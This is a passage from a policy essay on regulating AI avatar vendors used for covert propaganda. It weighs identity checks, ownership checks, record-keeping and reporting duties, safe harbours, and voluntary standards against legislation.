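Operators could avoid a volume limit by spreading their work over several accounts. Egan and Heim describe bank customers doing this after American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 a day. AI developers have more trouble splitting a project because they prefer a single large cluster of connected chips, whereas an operator can make each day's bulletin on a different account.

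Egan and Heim left smaller-scale misuse to other safeguards because monitoring every AI model would produce too much information and burden the industry. But they also suggested a two-level version, with a light identity check for all cloud customers and a full check for only the largest. An avatar law could copy that structure and reserve the full check for customers who want a risky feature, such as voice cloning.

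### Liability along the supply chain

In *Combatting deepfakes*, Miotti and Wasil (2024) proposed making companies liable for negligence at every stage of deepfake production. Companies that develop AI models, offer them to users or supply the computing power would have to take reasonable steps to prevent deepfakes. An avatar vendor would be covered because it offers models to users. Reasonable steps could include requiring verified accounts, monitoring customers and cutting off those who misuse the service. People who made or spread deepfakes would face criminal penalties.

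Miotti and Wasil's proposal tries to deal with substitute tools, which a duty on vendors alone can't do. It would let people reach such models only through online services that can withdraw access. An American or British law could require this of domestic developers but would be very hard to enforce against the makers of Kandinsky in Russia or LongCat in China. Anyone who had already downloaded those models could keep using them.

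Their definition of a deepfake also leaves out much of the propaganda that avatar vendors have produced. It covers only AI-generated voices, images and videos that were made without consent and that a reasonable person would mistake for real. The imitation of the historian Ronald Hutton clearly qualifies, but the Burkina Faso videos probably don't, because Connor Yeates had agreed to become an avatar.

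A negligence claim also requires a plaintiff who can show harm. Hutton could point to damage to his reputation, but a viewer in Ouagadougou who watched a misleading video would have trouble proving a loss. Negligence liability would therefore give vendors a strong financial reason to improve consent checks and a much weaker one to look for hidden sponsors.

Consumer Reports calls for voice vendors to collect card details, but this is one measure against scams rather than a full screening system. Like Miotti and Wasil's proposal, it doesn't explain how a vendor should find out who is paying its customer.

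### Four possible duties

A legislature that wanted to go further could choose among at least four designs. The costs below are for the earlier hypothetical vendor with a million customers, 20,000 of whom make news or political videos. They are based on $1.50 per identity check and, for companies, $50 per ownership check.

| Duty | Coverage | Burden | Privacy | Enforcement abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
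| Identity checks for everyone | Every account, but not hidden sponsors | $1.5 million, plus customers who give up | Every customer must prove who they are | Poor; customers can switch to a foreign vendor |
| Checks for risky features | Only customers who openly use those features | $30,000 for identity checks, plus reviews | Fewer documents, but a more sensitive list | Poor, though a regulator can test whether a foreign vendor sells the feature unchecked |
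| Ownership checks for businesses | Contractors and fronts that sign up as organisations | $5 million if a tenth of customers are companies | Mostly business records, some of them public | Depends on other countries' company registers |
| Records and reports | Every account, but usually after the misuse | Low for records, higher for reports | Depends on what vendors keep and who can see it | Needs help from the foreign vendor or its government |

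Checking every customer's identity would, in theory, give the widest coverage, but it would burden ordinary customers to address a rare problem. It would also end anonymous use of avatars for political speech. In the United States, that would invite a legal challenge, since the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995).

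Checks for risky features are much cheaper, but the law must define those features. If it covered political videos, officials would have to decide what counts as political, and a government like Venezuela's could use the same definition to find its critics. Copying a real person's voice is easier to define and doesn't depend on the message. A law limited to cloning would miss stock newsreader avatars, but vendors could choose to check customers who make political videos, as Synthesia does.

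Ownership checks come closest to identifying the hidden sponsor, as long as operators can't avoid them by signing up as individuals. A law could treat any account that has several users or asks for a business invoice as a business account. It would also have to cover agencies. The American cloud proposal would have required providers to ensure that foreign resellers verified their own customers. Under a similar duty, Lantern Row, the three-person Lisbon agency, would have to find out who ran the research institute before making its bulletins. Marta is in a better position to ask than the vendor, though she might lose the client by asking.

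A duty to keep records would burden honest customers the least, because vendors already hold login and payment data. Login records helped American investigators identify the RT employees, and requiring a court order could limit who sees such records. The two-year retention period in the cloud proposal would be a reasonable starting point, since investigations can take that long.

A reporting duty is more dangerous. Vendors required to report "suspected propaganda" would probably send the authorities many harmless political videos to protect themselves, just as banks over-report suspicious payments. Under the 2026 draft bill on cloud customers, American intelligence agencies would receive some verification results. A similar rule for avatar vendors could give those agencies a list of people who make political videos. A safer law would require reports only for specific findings, such as a sanctioned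 customer, and the authorities would need a court order to get other information.

These duties would all be hard to enforce across borders. The operator may be in Moscow, the vendor in a third country and the audience in Poland. The AI Act covers some foreign companies whose systems produce content used in the EU, but regulators may struggle to collect a fine from a vendor with no office or assets there. They could ask payment companies to cut off a vendor that ignored the law, which would hurt a vendor that sold monthly plans by card but would not affect a free model.

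### Paying vendors to look, not to file

Egan and Heim's account of American banking shows how much enforcement matters. Regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led banks to file far more reports, but customers also became more evasive, and more reports don't necessarily mean more criminals caught.

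Likewise, if a regulator fined vendors for missing passport copies, they would collect passport copies. The regulator could instead test whether vendors' checks work by inventing a front organisation, applying for an account and recording what the vendor asks, as Findley and colleagues did with company providers. On a cheap avatar plan, each test would cost $19 plus some staff time. Egan and Heim similarly suggest government spot checks of companies seeking large amounts of computing power, along with rewards for employees who report violations.

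Fining a vendor for every operator it missed would encourage vendors to refuse whole groups of customers who seem risky, as banks have done, which would hurt exiles and small foreign newsrooms. A safe harbour would reduce that incentive by protecting vendors from fines if they followed an approved procedure. Under the American cloud proposal, a provider could similarly avoid the identity rules if Commerce approved its programme for deterring abuse, though some commenters thought exemptions would defeat the rules' purpose.

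Under a safe harbour, a vendor has little financial reason to do more than the approved procedure requires. A regulator could protect only vendors that pass its tests, and withdraw protection from any that ignore warnings from their own moderators. The law should also give vendors a reason to avoid wrongful refusals. The cloud proposal included a requirement that providers plan for redress when they couldn't verify a customer. For a freelancer in Caracas with an expired passport, a quick appeal to a human reviewer could matter more than any other part of the law.

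### Voluntary standards or a statute?

Vendors can change their own rules in weeks, while the Commerce Department's cloud proposal has been unfinished for almost three years. Speed matters because a new open model can make a check much less useful overnight. There is also very little evidence on which checks catch operators, so a detailed statute might require a procedure that doesn't work. And if vendors set the standard, no government has to decide which political speakers are suspicious.

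Vendors could begin with modest commitments to search sanctions lists, ask who owns and funds any enterprise customer that wants political videos, and keep login records for a fixed time. They could also publish how many customers they checked, refused, and refused by mistake, which would give legislators some of the evidence they lack.

Careless vendors don't have to join a voluntary scheme. Egan and Heim likewise argued that nobody could enforce the safety commitments that leading American AI companies accepted in 2023, and that these were unlikely to change the behaviour of the wider industry. A vendor that checks its customers may also lose honest ones to a rival that doesn't. If a law required both to check, the careful vendor would at least not lose business to domestic competitors because of its checks.

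A statute can also legally protect vendors that warn each other about suspicious customers. Egan and Heim noted that antitrust law might restrict what competing cloud companies could share, although American authorities had said that a well-designed exchange of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A list of suspected propagandists is more sensitive than a list of malicious files, so a law could specify what vendors may share and for how long, and give customers a right to correct mistakes.

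Legislation is therefore easier to justify for record-keeping, information sharing and appeals, where vendors need common rules or legal protection. Compulsory passport checks are much harder to justify, because nobody has shown that they would stop many operators. A legislature could pass rules on the first three now, require vendors to publish their screening results, and then decide whether to make passport checks compulsory.
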